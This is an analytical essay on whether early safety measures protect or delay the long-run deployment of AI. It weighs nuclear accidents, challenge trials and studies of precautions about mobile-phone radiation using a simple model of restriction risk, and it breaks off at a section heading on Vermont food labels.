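# Whether early safety measures protect or slow the long-run deployment of AI

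## The question and how to test it

Companies and governments often add protective measures to a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Drug makers run trials, nuclear operators build containment domes, and AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a weapon. These measures take time and money, but they may also keep a technology in use longer by preventing an accident or public anger that would have led to a ban. People have argued for decades about which effect is larger, and AI developers, their critics and lawmakers now have the same argument about AI.

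A safeguard here means any measure meant to reduce harm from a technology, such as testing, a technical limit, a staged release or an outside audit. It is voluntary if the developer adopts it without being legally required to. Backlash means organised public opposition through boycotts, protests, hostile votes or campaigns for new laws, not individual dislike. A lasting restriction is a ban, moratorium or rule that for years keeps deployment well below what it would otherwise have been. The question is only how safeguards affect deployment, not whether they are worth having, since a safeguard that saves lives can be worth having even if it slows the technology down.

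### Three positions

People who think safeguards protect deployment usually reason from nuclear power. An opinion article in Gizmodo blames a few early failures of safety engineering for the public's refusal to accept nuclear energy, despite its good overall risk record. More generally, they argue that early harm, followed by regulatory overreaction, can permanently limit a technology's benefits. An early 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, applied this argument to AI, warning that one large disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues more mildly that public alarm about new technologies leads to demands for government intervention, so transparency helps the industry succeed in the long term. According to The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits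 of AI*, people in nanotechnology had the same worry after the public turned against genetically modified crops.

Social media is a more recent example. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on years of safety work at companies including TikTok. Vykhrest argues that after the scandals of the late 2010s, lawmakers hurriedly wrote blunt laws such as Germany's NetzDG, which deals with illegal speech online. Vykhrest also argues that companies get essentially one chance at public trust, and that adding safety after launch costs far more than designing it in. If so, an early safeguard may cause less delay than a late one. But the platforms kept growing under laws that may have been clumsy, so their history doesn't clearly show that neglecting safety early slows deployment later.

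Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the argument about its own industry in 2024. *The case for targeted regulation* warns that if governments wait, the result may be "knee-jerk regulation that hampers progress" and also fails to prevent the risks. The company added that its safety research had repeatedly produced unexpected benefits for AI science in general, so well-designed requirements might even speed up progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's founding aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and its rivals start competing on safety. But the same essay calls for slower gains in AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up, which is an argument for accepting delay rather than avoiding it. The public also tends to judge a whole industry by one firm's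 conduct. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, would do to every AI developer.

Critics of early safeguards mostly start from the burden on companies. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) warns that regulation can be a "death knell" for an industry, and adds that the regulation Amodei wants is conveniently the kind Anthropic can afford. Unpredictable intervention is a separate burden. After the US government used export-control powers against an Anthropic model in June 2026, the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer wrote that such arbitrary action would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Their complaint was about a government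 order, so it applies to developers' voluntary safeguards only if those safeguards make such orders more likely.

Rules may also be hard to loosen. Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that regulators get blamed when a product they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when one goes well and no blame for failing to approve a good one. They therefore have little reason to drop a precaution.

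Safeguards may also frighten people. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds its customers of danger. The historian Richard Popp, whose research Gioino cites, found that by the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flying or maintenance work, since any of these might bring a crash to mind. Amodei has replied to this kind of criticism that the public distrusts AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. The airline example supports publicizing safeguards less rather than reducing them, because airlines kept doing the maintenance they left out of their advertisements.

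The AI industry is divided on this question. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown, while the head of the chip maker Nvidia and the US president dismissed their fears as fearmongering. All three companies have a stake in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic has told corporate customers that its attention to safety makes its models less risky to buy.

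Safeguards may also matter little either way if the public is angry about something else. The best current evidence comes from opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed polls on this opposition and concluded that distrust of technology companies and scepticism about AI were not the main drivers. The headline of TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) summarises the argument. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, puts opposition at roughly 70% in both US parties, whether or not people live near a data centre. Garimella thinks the complaint about bills is mostly mistaken, since data centres had not raised electricity prices through 2024, and blames the small number of jobs, low trust and the lack of any benefit that residents can see. Amodei's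 June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also treats the hostility as largely an expression of wider economic anxiety about AI, but it rejects the idea that AI merely needs better marketing and holds that people worry because the risks are real.

These writers disagree about what the grievance is, but none of them thinks that more safety testing of AI models would have won over a town council. That is a fair point about data centres, but it may not apply to the models themselves, because a town can refuse a building over noise while a national legislature restricts AI models for different reasons.

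### Reducing harm, and being seen to

A safeguard can make a restriction less likely by preventing the accident that would have provoked it, even if nobody outside the company knows about the safeguard. It can also do so by reassuring people, but only if they know about it and trust it. A visible safeguard is one that the public or lawmakers know about, whether or not it reduces harm.

Preventing accidents and reassuring the public are separate effects, and a safety measure often has one without the other. Airline maintenance prevents crashes out of the public's sight, while a published safety policy may reassure people without preventing anything. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that the public and lawmakers had no way to check whether any AI company was following its own policy. A policy that a company doesn't follow could delay a restriction for some years and then make the eventual reaction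 worse. Public anger after an accident also doesn't closely match the engineering lessons. Korzekwa observes that Chernobyl made a strong case for building reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a case for having none.

It is just as easy to confuse a setback with a lasting restriction. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports J.P. Morgan Asset Management's count that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the United States went against development in November 2026. The bank's strategist Stephanie Aliaga expected longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays, but noted that earlier efforts to slow construction had either been temporary or had "struggled to advance". A month after the vote, nobody can know whether it was a setback or the start of a lasting restriction. Italy's ban on nuclear power is a clearer case of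 a lasting restriction.

Some restrictions last because they prevent the experiments or cost reductions that could lead people to lift them. Korzekwa gives the example of solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. Opposition has stopped even small experiments, so nobody has shown the method to be safe, and opponents cite this as a reason not to experiment. Restrictions can also keep costs high. A technology usually gets cheaper as people build more of it, so one that is restricted can stay expensive and have few defenders.

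### A simple model of the trade-off

The following model is an illustration. Nobody measured its numbers, and their only use is to show how the pieces fit together.

Suppose a technology yields 1 unit of benefit a year, and people discount future benefits at a rate p. Each year there is a chance h that a restriction arrives and leaves only a share r of the benefit from then on. The value of the technology at launch is

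V = r/p + (1 − r)/(p + h)

The first term, r/p, is the value of the share of the benefit that survives any restriction and so arrives every year forever. The rest arrives only until a restriction is imposed. The chance of losing it, h, acts like an addition to the discount rate, p, so this part is discounted at p + h. Strictly, p and h are continuous rates, but this makes little difference at these sizes. A safeguard that delays launch by d years multiplies the whole value by e^(−pd).

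If p = 5%, r = 0.2 and h = 4%, the value is 4 + 8.9 = 12.9. With no risk of restriction it would be 20, so the risk removes more than a third of the technology's potential value. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of restriction to 1%, the value rises to 17.3, before counting any delay. The break-even delay is the longest delay the safeguards can cause before they reduce deployment more than they protect it. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the value with safeguards to the value without them, divided by p, or about 5.9 years in this example.

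The strength of this argument for safeguards depends heavily on the assumptions. If the safeguards cut the chance only from 4% to 3.5%, the break-even delay falls to about 0.8 years. If there is a 20% chance each year that the authorities lift restrictions, so that they last five years on average, even the full cut from 4% to 1% justifies a delay of only about 1.7 years.

| Restriction | Yearly chance, without and with safeguards | Value without | Value with, before delay | Break-even delay |
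|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, leaves 20% of the benefit | 4% → 1% | 12.9 | 17.3 | 5.9 years |
| Permanent, leaves 20% | 4% → 3.5% | 12.9 | 13.4 | 0.8 years |
| Lasts five years on average, leaves 20% | 4% → 1% | 17.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 years |
| Permanent and total ban | 4% → 1% | 11.1 | 16.7 | 8.1 years |
| Permanent but mild, leaves 80% | 4% → 1% | 18.2 | 19.3 | 1.2 years |
| Permanent, leaves 20%; safeguards alarm the public | 4% → 5% | 12.9 | 12.0 | none |

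In these terms, someone who thinks safeguards protect deployment believes that they lower h a good deal and that restrictions last. Someone who thinks the real grievances are jobs and electricity bills believes that safeguards barely change h, so almost any delay is a net loss. If safeguards alarm people, they raise h, and in the last row of the table this does as much damage as a 1.4-year delay, even if the safeguards take no time. A safeguard that hardened into a permanent rule and took away a tenth of the benefit every year would do as much damage as a 2.1-year delay. If it also cut h from 4% to 1%, it could still delay deployment by up to 3.8 years before becoming a net loss.

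So the answer depends mainly on how much safeguards lower the chance of a restriction and on how long restrictions last. It also depends on how heavily one discounts the future. At a discount rate of 10%, the 5.9 years in the first row falls to 1.8, and at 2% it rises to about 23. A company that needs revenue soon and a government that plans for generations ahead could therefore disagree about whether to have a safeguard even if they agreed on every fact about it.

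The model assumes that nothing bad happens during the delay, but a less careful rival might launch in the meantime and cause the feared accident. It also treats the chance of restriction as the same every year, although that chance may depend more on how widely people use the technology than on how much time has passed. It counts the technology's whole benefit, but a single firm receives only part of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a gap between what firms choose to spend on safety and what would be best for their industry. The model also leaves out the harm itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mentions several fuller economic models that include it, among them work by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans on how people adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms.

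### Why history is hard to read

Simply checking whether past technologies with more safeguards spread further would be misleading, because people's fear of a technology leads to both more safeguards and more restrictions. Safeguards would look harmful even if every one of them had helped, much as medicine would look harmful if we compared the health of people who take a lot of it with that of people who take none.

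Accidents raise a similar difficulty. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, points out that safety regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe stopped the building of plants in the United States. Opponents of a technology cite its disasters for decades afterwards. They may do so because the disasters turned them against it, or because a memorable disaster is useful to people who already opposed it. Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, thinks both happen and does not know how to separate them.

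There are also few cases, and they are not a random sample. Korzekwa's essay draws on studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group chose these cases because someone had held back from a valuable technology. They can show that restraint happens and what people lose by it, but not how often it happens, because technologies that spread without much trouble were left out.

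The biggest problem is that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. An opinion article in The Hill praises the limits that scientists proposed for biotechnology laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and notes that the state now leads in discovering new medicines. The limits may have helped by calming the public. But Cambridge had leading universities anyway, and the article names California, where Cambridge's rules didn't apply, as the other leader. It also gives Senator Ted Kennedy much of the credit for preventing *excessive* regulation, so a critic of safeguards could cite the same history against them. The state's success alone cannot show whether the limits helped or hindered it.

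Stronger evidence can come from comparing countries that have the same technology but different rules, although they will differ in other ways too. The order of events can also rule out some causes. If a restriction was already under way before an accident, the accident did not cause it. Experiments can show how people react to a warning or a safety label, but not how they will vote ten years later.

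### Four questions for each case

Cases become easier to compare if one asks the same things about each of them:

1. What was the measure?
2. When did it come, relative to the first products?
3. Who could see it?
4. What restriction followed, and for how long?

The kind of measure matters because some are much easier to undo than others. Amodei says a company can revise its own safety framework as it learns, while a law is much harder to change. Timing matters because a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are clear, control has become difficult (the Collingridge dilemma). An early measure may therefore address the wrong problem. In Amodei's account of Anthropic's own policies, if a fixed list of requirements is written in advance, 95% of the effort will very likely go to items that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest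 risks are not on the list. Asking who could see the measure helps to separate preventing harm from reassuring people. The last question establishes the size and length of the restriction, which are the most important inputs to the model.

Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, show how this works and what its limits are. The safety measure was ethics review, which boards at research institutions enforce. It came late, after early trials had caused a public outcry. Researchers and regulators could see it, and Korzekwa says the norm behind it is now so strong that a company that defied it might not survive. No general ban followed, but such trials stayed rare, with at least 60 counted worldwide between 1970 and 2018. The first one for a covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual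 route. Korzekwa estimates that earlier trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

The history of challenge trials can be read as a warning about adopting safeguards too late. On this reading, careless researchers outraged the public, and strict rules have held the method back ever since. Another reading is that the safeguard itself became the restriction, since review boards now keep the trials rare. To decide between these readings, one would want to find a country whose researchers adopted ethics review before any scandal and count how many challenge trials it allowed.

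## How accidents lead to lasting restrictions: nuclear power

Nuclear power is the example people most often give of accidents holding back a technology. In the usual account, a reactor fails, journalists cover it, and people lose trust in the industry and demand action. The government then tightens the rules or closes plants, and industries that gain from the restriction help keep it in place. A safeguard could interrupt this sequence at several points, but some of the steps have much stronger evidence than others.

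### Why a small release can cause a large reaction

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some risks that experts rate as minor cause strong public concern and large economic losses. In their account, in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, concern can grow at two stages. First, scientists, journalists, cultural groups and friends act as "amplification stations", passing on information about an event and making the risk seem larger or smaller. Then people respond, for example by protesting or avoiding a product, and their response has further effects, such as new regulations or a stigma on the whole technology. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, compares these further effects to ripples that can spread far beyond the original event.

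This is more a list of things to look for than a theory that makes predictions. Concern may grow or shrink at either stage, so almost any outcome fits. The word "amplification" also suggests that the experts' estimate is the right level of concern, though people may reasonably care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the operator told the truth.

The psychologist Paul Slovic claimed in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) describes the survey behind this claim. Respondents considered 45 news events about the management of a fictitious nuclear plant and rated how much each event, on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it.

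If that is right, a company can't easily build up enough trust in good years to survive a bad one. But respondents judged each event alone, so the survey couldn't show how decades of safe operation affect trust, or how long a loss of trust lasts. Two later surveys, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), found that people's reactions also depended on how much they had trusted the nuclear industry or the food supply beforehand. Trust earned before an accident may therefore still help afterward.

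### Three Mile Island: the containment worked

On 28 March 1979, equipment failure and operator error caused a reactor at Three Mile Island to lose coolant, and part of its core melted. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, kept most of the radioactive material inside. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that nearby residents received an average dose of 1.7 millirem, less than two days of normal background radiation. The highest dose outside the plant was roughly that of two mammograms. The US nuclear regulator found no injuries.

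The political reaction was much larger. Two days after the accident began, television newsreader Walter Cronkite called it the worst nuclear plant accident of the atomic age and said it could get much worse. President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, reportedly told his staff that the accident was minor but refused to say so publicly because he was worried about the anti-nuclear wing of his party. In March he had called for faster licensing of nuclear plants, but by April he described nuclear power as "a last resort". The commission he appointed recommended abolishing the regulator and postponing new operating licences. More rules and stricter enforcement followed, and the industry set up a body to police itself.

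The containment building was an early and highly visible safeguard, and it limited the harm as its designers intended. But it couldn't prevent the accident or keep it from frightening people, and for several days nobody could be sure that the building would hold. In the previous section's model, a safeguard like this may do little to reduce the yearly chance of a restriction, though it may still make the restriction milder or shorter. The United States never banned nuclear power, and utilities went on opening reactors that were already under construction. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today. A large release of radiation might well have led to harsher restrictions.

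The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also can't explain the whole American decline, because orders for new reactors had already collapsed. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The industry was already in serious economic trouble because electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected, coal was a strong competitor, and construction costs were rising.

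Poberejsky and Gex reply that the later cancellations were different. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than cancelling one on paper, so something had clearly got worse, though not necessarily the fear of another accident. One utility group in Washington State had tried to build five plants on three sites with three different designs, and its default was one of the largest municipal bond defaults in US history.

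Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. They compare the country after 1979 with a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier nuclear growth resembled America's. The estimate holds only if the United States would otherwise have kept pace with that mix, which is doubtful because reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident. The accident probably deepened the slump and made recovery harder, but 200 reactors is too many to attribute to it.

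### Chernobyl: who used the accident

The explosions at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 blew open a reactor that had no full containment building. Radioactive material escaped for about nine days and fell across much of Europe. The British government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms, in some cases until 2012. The Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and admitted the accident to the world only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how people came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%.

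*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) is the most detailed study of the consequences. It compares the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After the accident, growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on which other factors were adjusted for. The fall was 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and at most 0.3 in the others.

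These numbers are hard to interpret because reactors take years to build, and most of those due to open in the late 1980s resulted from decisions made in the 1970s. The earlier collapse in American orders would have reduced openings at about this time even without Chernobyl. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could have reduced openings soon after the accident, but the earlier drop in orders would still account for some of the fall. Another study, summarised by IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, found that by the 1990s every large, rich country with fast-growing electricity demand already had reactors. That would explain why few new countries adopted nuclear power, but not why countries that already had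 it stopped building reactors.

Makarin and colleagues are more convincing about how the politics changed. They compared donations to American political campaigns from 381 fossil-fuel companies with those from other firms. The fossil-fuel companies' donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle and stayed high for about a decade. After Fukushima, they rose by about 145%. The estimates for the 1980s and 1990s are statistically weak, but the voting records are consistent with them. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they received more fossil-fuel money, mainly on close votes. This doesn't prove that the money changed votes, because donors may have been rewarding politicians who had already changed their minds.

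The British evidence leaves less room for other explanations. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and the Conservative government wanted nuclear power partly to reduce its dependence on coal miners. After Chernobyl, members sponsored by mining unions gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other members, when the average was 0.02. Members sponsored by other unions showed no increase, and those sponsored by mining unions did not start talking more about health or clean water. The difference appeared only in 1987, as a general election approached, so political opportunity seems a more likely cause than sudden fear.

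These groups had opposed nuclear power for years before Chernobyl, and the accident made other people more willing to listen to them. A safeguard that prevents an accident denies such opponents their best argument, though it won't end their opposition. The coal industry's stake may also help explain why the reaction varied so much between countries. Qian found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Distance from the accident explains little. The Kennan Institute notes that the countries nearest to Chernobyl seem the least deterred by it, and that Ukraine came to get more than half its electricity from nuclear power.

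The restriction may have raised the risk of another accident. Because democracies built so few new plants after Chernobyl, they kept old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Makarin and colleagues find that older reactors have more safety incidents.

### Fukushima: one plant's wall and another's

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami, reportedly up to 14 metres high, towards Japan's north-eastern coast. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had a 5.7-metre sea wall and kept its backup generators in basements that were not watertight. The water disabled the generators, the cooling failed and three reactors melted down. The chairman of Japan's independent investigation called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher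 ground behind a 14.7-metre wall. It shut down safely, and people sheltered there afterwards.

Onagawa is close to a test of whether one operator can protect its business by spending more on safety than its neighbours. Onagawa's seawall protected the plant, but Japan still suspended operations at the country's 54 reactors, including Onagawa's. This is the problem of shared reputation, in which the public judges a whole industry by the conduct of one firm. A higher seawall at Fukushima would have done more to keep Onagawa running than anything Onagawa's owner could have built at its own plant.

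Germany closed its reactors because of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, but it had already planned to close them before the accident. Germans had protested against nuclear plants since the 1970s, and the Green party was founded partly to oppose nuclear power. A government that included the Greens banned new reactors and negotiated a complete phase-out by 2022. After 2009, Angela Merkel's new coalition extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident, an estimated 250,000 people joined protests across Germany. The government suspended the extensions within days and restored the 2022 deadline within three months. It made both decisions before the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation published its first report on the accident in 2013.

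An organised movement in Germany already had a plan, and the accident in Japan gave it the political strength to revive that plan. So the German decision didn't depend on a careful study of what had gone wrong in Japan, or of whether German reactors had the same weakness. Better safeguards at German plants could hardly have prevented the decision, since nothing had gone wrong at them.

### What closing the reactors cost

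*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The paper uses a machine-learning model trained on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce with and without those reactors. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The paper concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

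An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), put the cost at $12 billion a year, so the estimate is sensitive to method. That version also estimated more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 19,200 deaths between 2011 and 2023, or roughly 1,500 a year. This figure is probably too high because it assumes that coal replaced almost all the lost electricity.

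The 2020 version found that nuclear plants' operating profits fell by $1.6 billion a year, while those of plants burning hard coal and lignite, a soft brown coal, rose by about $0.7 billion. The four large companies that owned Germany's reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, so the closures hurt them less than they would have hurt a purely nuclear company. They opposed the policy but had less reason to fight it.

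Japan's shutdown also led to deaths. It made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) estimate that these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years. Their accident toll includes 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and about 130 projected deaths from radiation. The comparison depends on extending their results to all of Japan.

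Despite such costs, 81% of residents supported the German policy in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power plant. If so, a restriction can last even when it does more harm than the accident that led to it, because few people know that the restriction has harmed them.

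### How long the restrictions lasted

Nuclear restrictions have usually lasted for decades, although some have ended or are now ending.

| Country | Restriction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stricter rules and a long halt to new projects after 1979 | Three new reactors in the past three decades; the government now wants to quadruple capacity by mid-century |
| Italy | Closure of its plants after a 1987 referendum | The government has announced new nuclear plans |
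| Germany | Return in 2011 to a complete phase-out | The last of 17 reactors closed in 2023 |
| Japan | Suspension of its 54 reactors after 2011 | Restarts began in 2015 |

Treating a restriction as permanent is therefore a reasonable approximation in the previous section's model. At a discount rate of 5%, a restriction that lasts 40 years, about the time since Italy's referendum, destroys 86% as much value as one that lasts forever. But only some countries imposed such restrictions, and world nuclear capacity kept growing after Chernobyl, although more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

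Governments have mostly changed their minds about nuclear power because they needed the electricity, not because people had forgotten the accidents. South Korea paused its phase-out over worries about energy security. In the United States, the reasons now include climate change, national security and rising demand for power, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. President Trump has signed four executive orders to expand nuclear power, and expansion has support in both parties. Technology companies are also signing large contracts for nuclear electricity, partly to run AI data centres.

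Lifting a restriction does not replace the reactors that went unbuilt while it was in force. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* argues that the main obstacle now is the cost of construction rather than fear. The two are hard to separate, because the industry built very little for decades and so had few chances to learn how to build cheaply. The simple model understates the damage in a case like this because it assumes that the full benefit returns as soon as a restriction ends.

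The American revival could also restart the sequence. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* notes that Trump fired a member of the nuclear regulator's commission without cause a few weeks after signing the orders, which raised doubts about the regulator's independence. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that towns will oppose new plants if they bear the risks and see little of the economic benefit. Faster licensing would help the industry build sooner, but if an accident followed, people would remember that the government had weakened the regulator.

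## Whether visible precautions reassure or alarm people

The public usually hears about a safeguard when nothing has gone wrong. People may conclude either that somebody competent is in charge or that there must be something to fear. Whether a developer should publicise its safeguards or adopt them quietly depends on which reaction is more common.

### What people can infer from a precaution

Visible precautions can reasonably either reassure or alarm people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and believes the authorities are three times as likely to take a precaution against a dangerous technology as against a safe one. If this person hears of a precaution, they should raise their estimate to 25%. The precaution also removes some of the harm, but it has to remove more than 60% to leave them less worried than before. Someone who already thought the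 chance of danger was 90% would raise it only to 96%, and would feel reassured if the precaution removed just 7% of the harm.

More generally, let p be the chance of danger that someone had in mind beforehand, and let k be how many times likelier they think a precaution is if the danger is real. The precaution reassures them only if they expect it to remove more than this share of the harm:

(1 − p)(1 − 1/k)

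The numbers above are invented, but the formula helps show when each reaction is likely. People who already know about a danger learn little from a precaution against it, so it should mostly reassure them. A precaution against something people had never worried about is more likely to alarm them. Being able to avoid a product also helps, because it lets people remove most of their own risk. Trust in the authorities can make a precaution more reassuring, because people expect it to work, but also more alarming, because they assume the authorities had a good reason for taking it. People who think officials act only for show will find a precaution neither alarming nor reassuring.

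The points above concern what people learn from a precaution. A precaution may also simply remind people of a danger, which could worry even those who learn nothing new from it.

### Mobile phones and their masts

Researchers have studied this question most closely for radiation from mobile phones and their base stations. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that the radiation harms people, but some uncertainty remains, and many governments have recommended precautions, partly to calm the public.

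*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested whether precautions calm people. In the study, 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text that mentioned a debate about the risk and said that, according to an international commission, existing exposure limits were adequate. Some participants read only this text. Others also read about one of three precautions: a recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep base stations away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time.

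On a scale from 1 to 7, all three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that did not. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time, although the result for the recommendation to keep exposure low was not quite significant on its own. The published statistics imply that the precautions explained about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the extra sentence was about local authorities that wanted residents to have a say in where base stations went. It had no significant effect on how threatened people felt but lowered their trust in the protection of public health.

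These texts were a poor test of how people react to adopted safeguards, because none of them described a precaution that protected the readers. An Austrian who learns that Switzerland has much stricter limits may reasonably wonder why Austria doesn't. The texts also introduced the precaution right after an official assurance that the existing limits were enough, in two cases with the word "nevertheless", which could well make a reader suspicious.

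A larger study, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006), tested 639 people at two Swiss universities and again found signs of alarm and no gain in trust. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries. The alarm was weaker and appeared in only some of the comparisons, but there was no sign of reassurance either.

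*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2020) combined the results of such experiments. On average, information about precautions raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for base stations, or roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen person who had read about a precaution would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect.

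Some of this worry may have little to do with precautions, since a reminder of the radiation may be enough to cause concern. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) mentions a study in which people tended to become more worried after reading any brochure about the radiation, even one that covered only other topics, such as the technology.

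The extra worry may also be too small to matter. Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, found that people who had read precautionary advice felt no more anxious and reported no more symptoms when researchers pretended to expose them to a wireless antenna. The advice seemed to raise concern mainly among people who were not generally anxious, perhaps because they had not been worrying about phones before.

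Böhmert also summarises two studies that are less encouraging for developers. In a 2010 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, people rated advice on reducing their exposure as more trustworthy and useful than technical facts. Yet those who read the advice were less willing to accept a base station near their homes than those who read a few short facts. For a company that needs planning permission, this willingness matters more than how worried people say they are. A 2004 survey asked about the precautions in a British government leaflet. For each precaution, 40% to 50% of people said that it made them more concerned, and only 20% to 30% said less. But fewer than a third recognised the advice, so most people may not know about a safeguard even after a government has publicised it.

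The kind of precaution may matter too. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece. One group read basic facts about radiofrequency radiation. A second group also read how to reduce their exposure when using a phone. The last group read all of this and an explanation of the difference between precaution, which guards against a possible danger, and prevention, which guards against a proven one.

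The practical advice made people more confident that they could reduce their exposure, by 0.37 standard deviations, and left their trust in the authorities unchanged. Average worry was 3.31 out of 7 with the basic facts, 3.44 with the advice and 3.61 with the longer explanation. Only the longer explanation raised worry significantly above the level with the basic facts alone. Trying to reassure people by explaining the idea of precaution therefore seems to be a mistake.

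Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that people feel more in control when they can act on a precaution themselves, while stricter official limits leave them dependent on other people's decisions. This fits the point about choice, but the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of precaution. The small rise in worry after the practical advice was about half the average rise in the earlier experiments, so the advice may still have alarmed people, but less.

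Average worry was 4.30 in Greece and 2.55 in Germany, although Greece has stricter exposure limits. This difference was much larger than any effect of the texts. But the stricter limits may have caused the worry or been a response to it, so the small effects in the experiments are more informative.

In the simple model from the first section, alarming safeguards raised the yearly chance of a restriction from 4% to 5%. The phone experiments make some increase plausible, but they can't show how large it would be, because nobody knows how many votes or protests would result from a quarter-point rise on a scale of worry.

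### Food labels in Vermont

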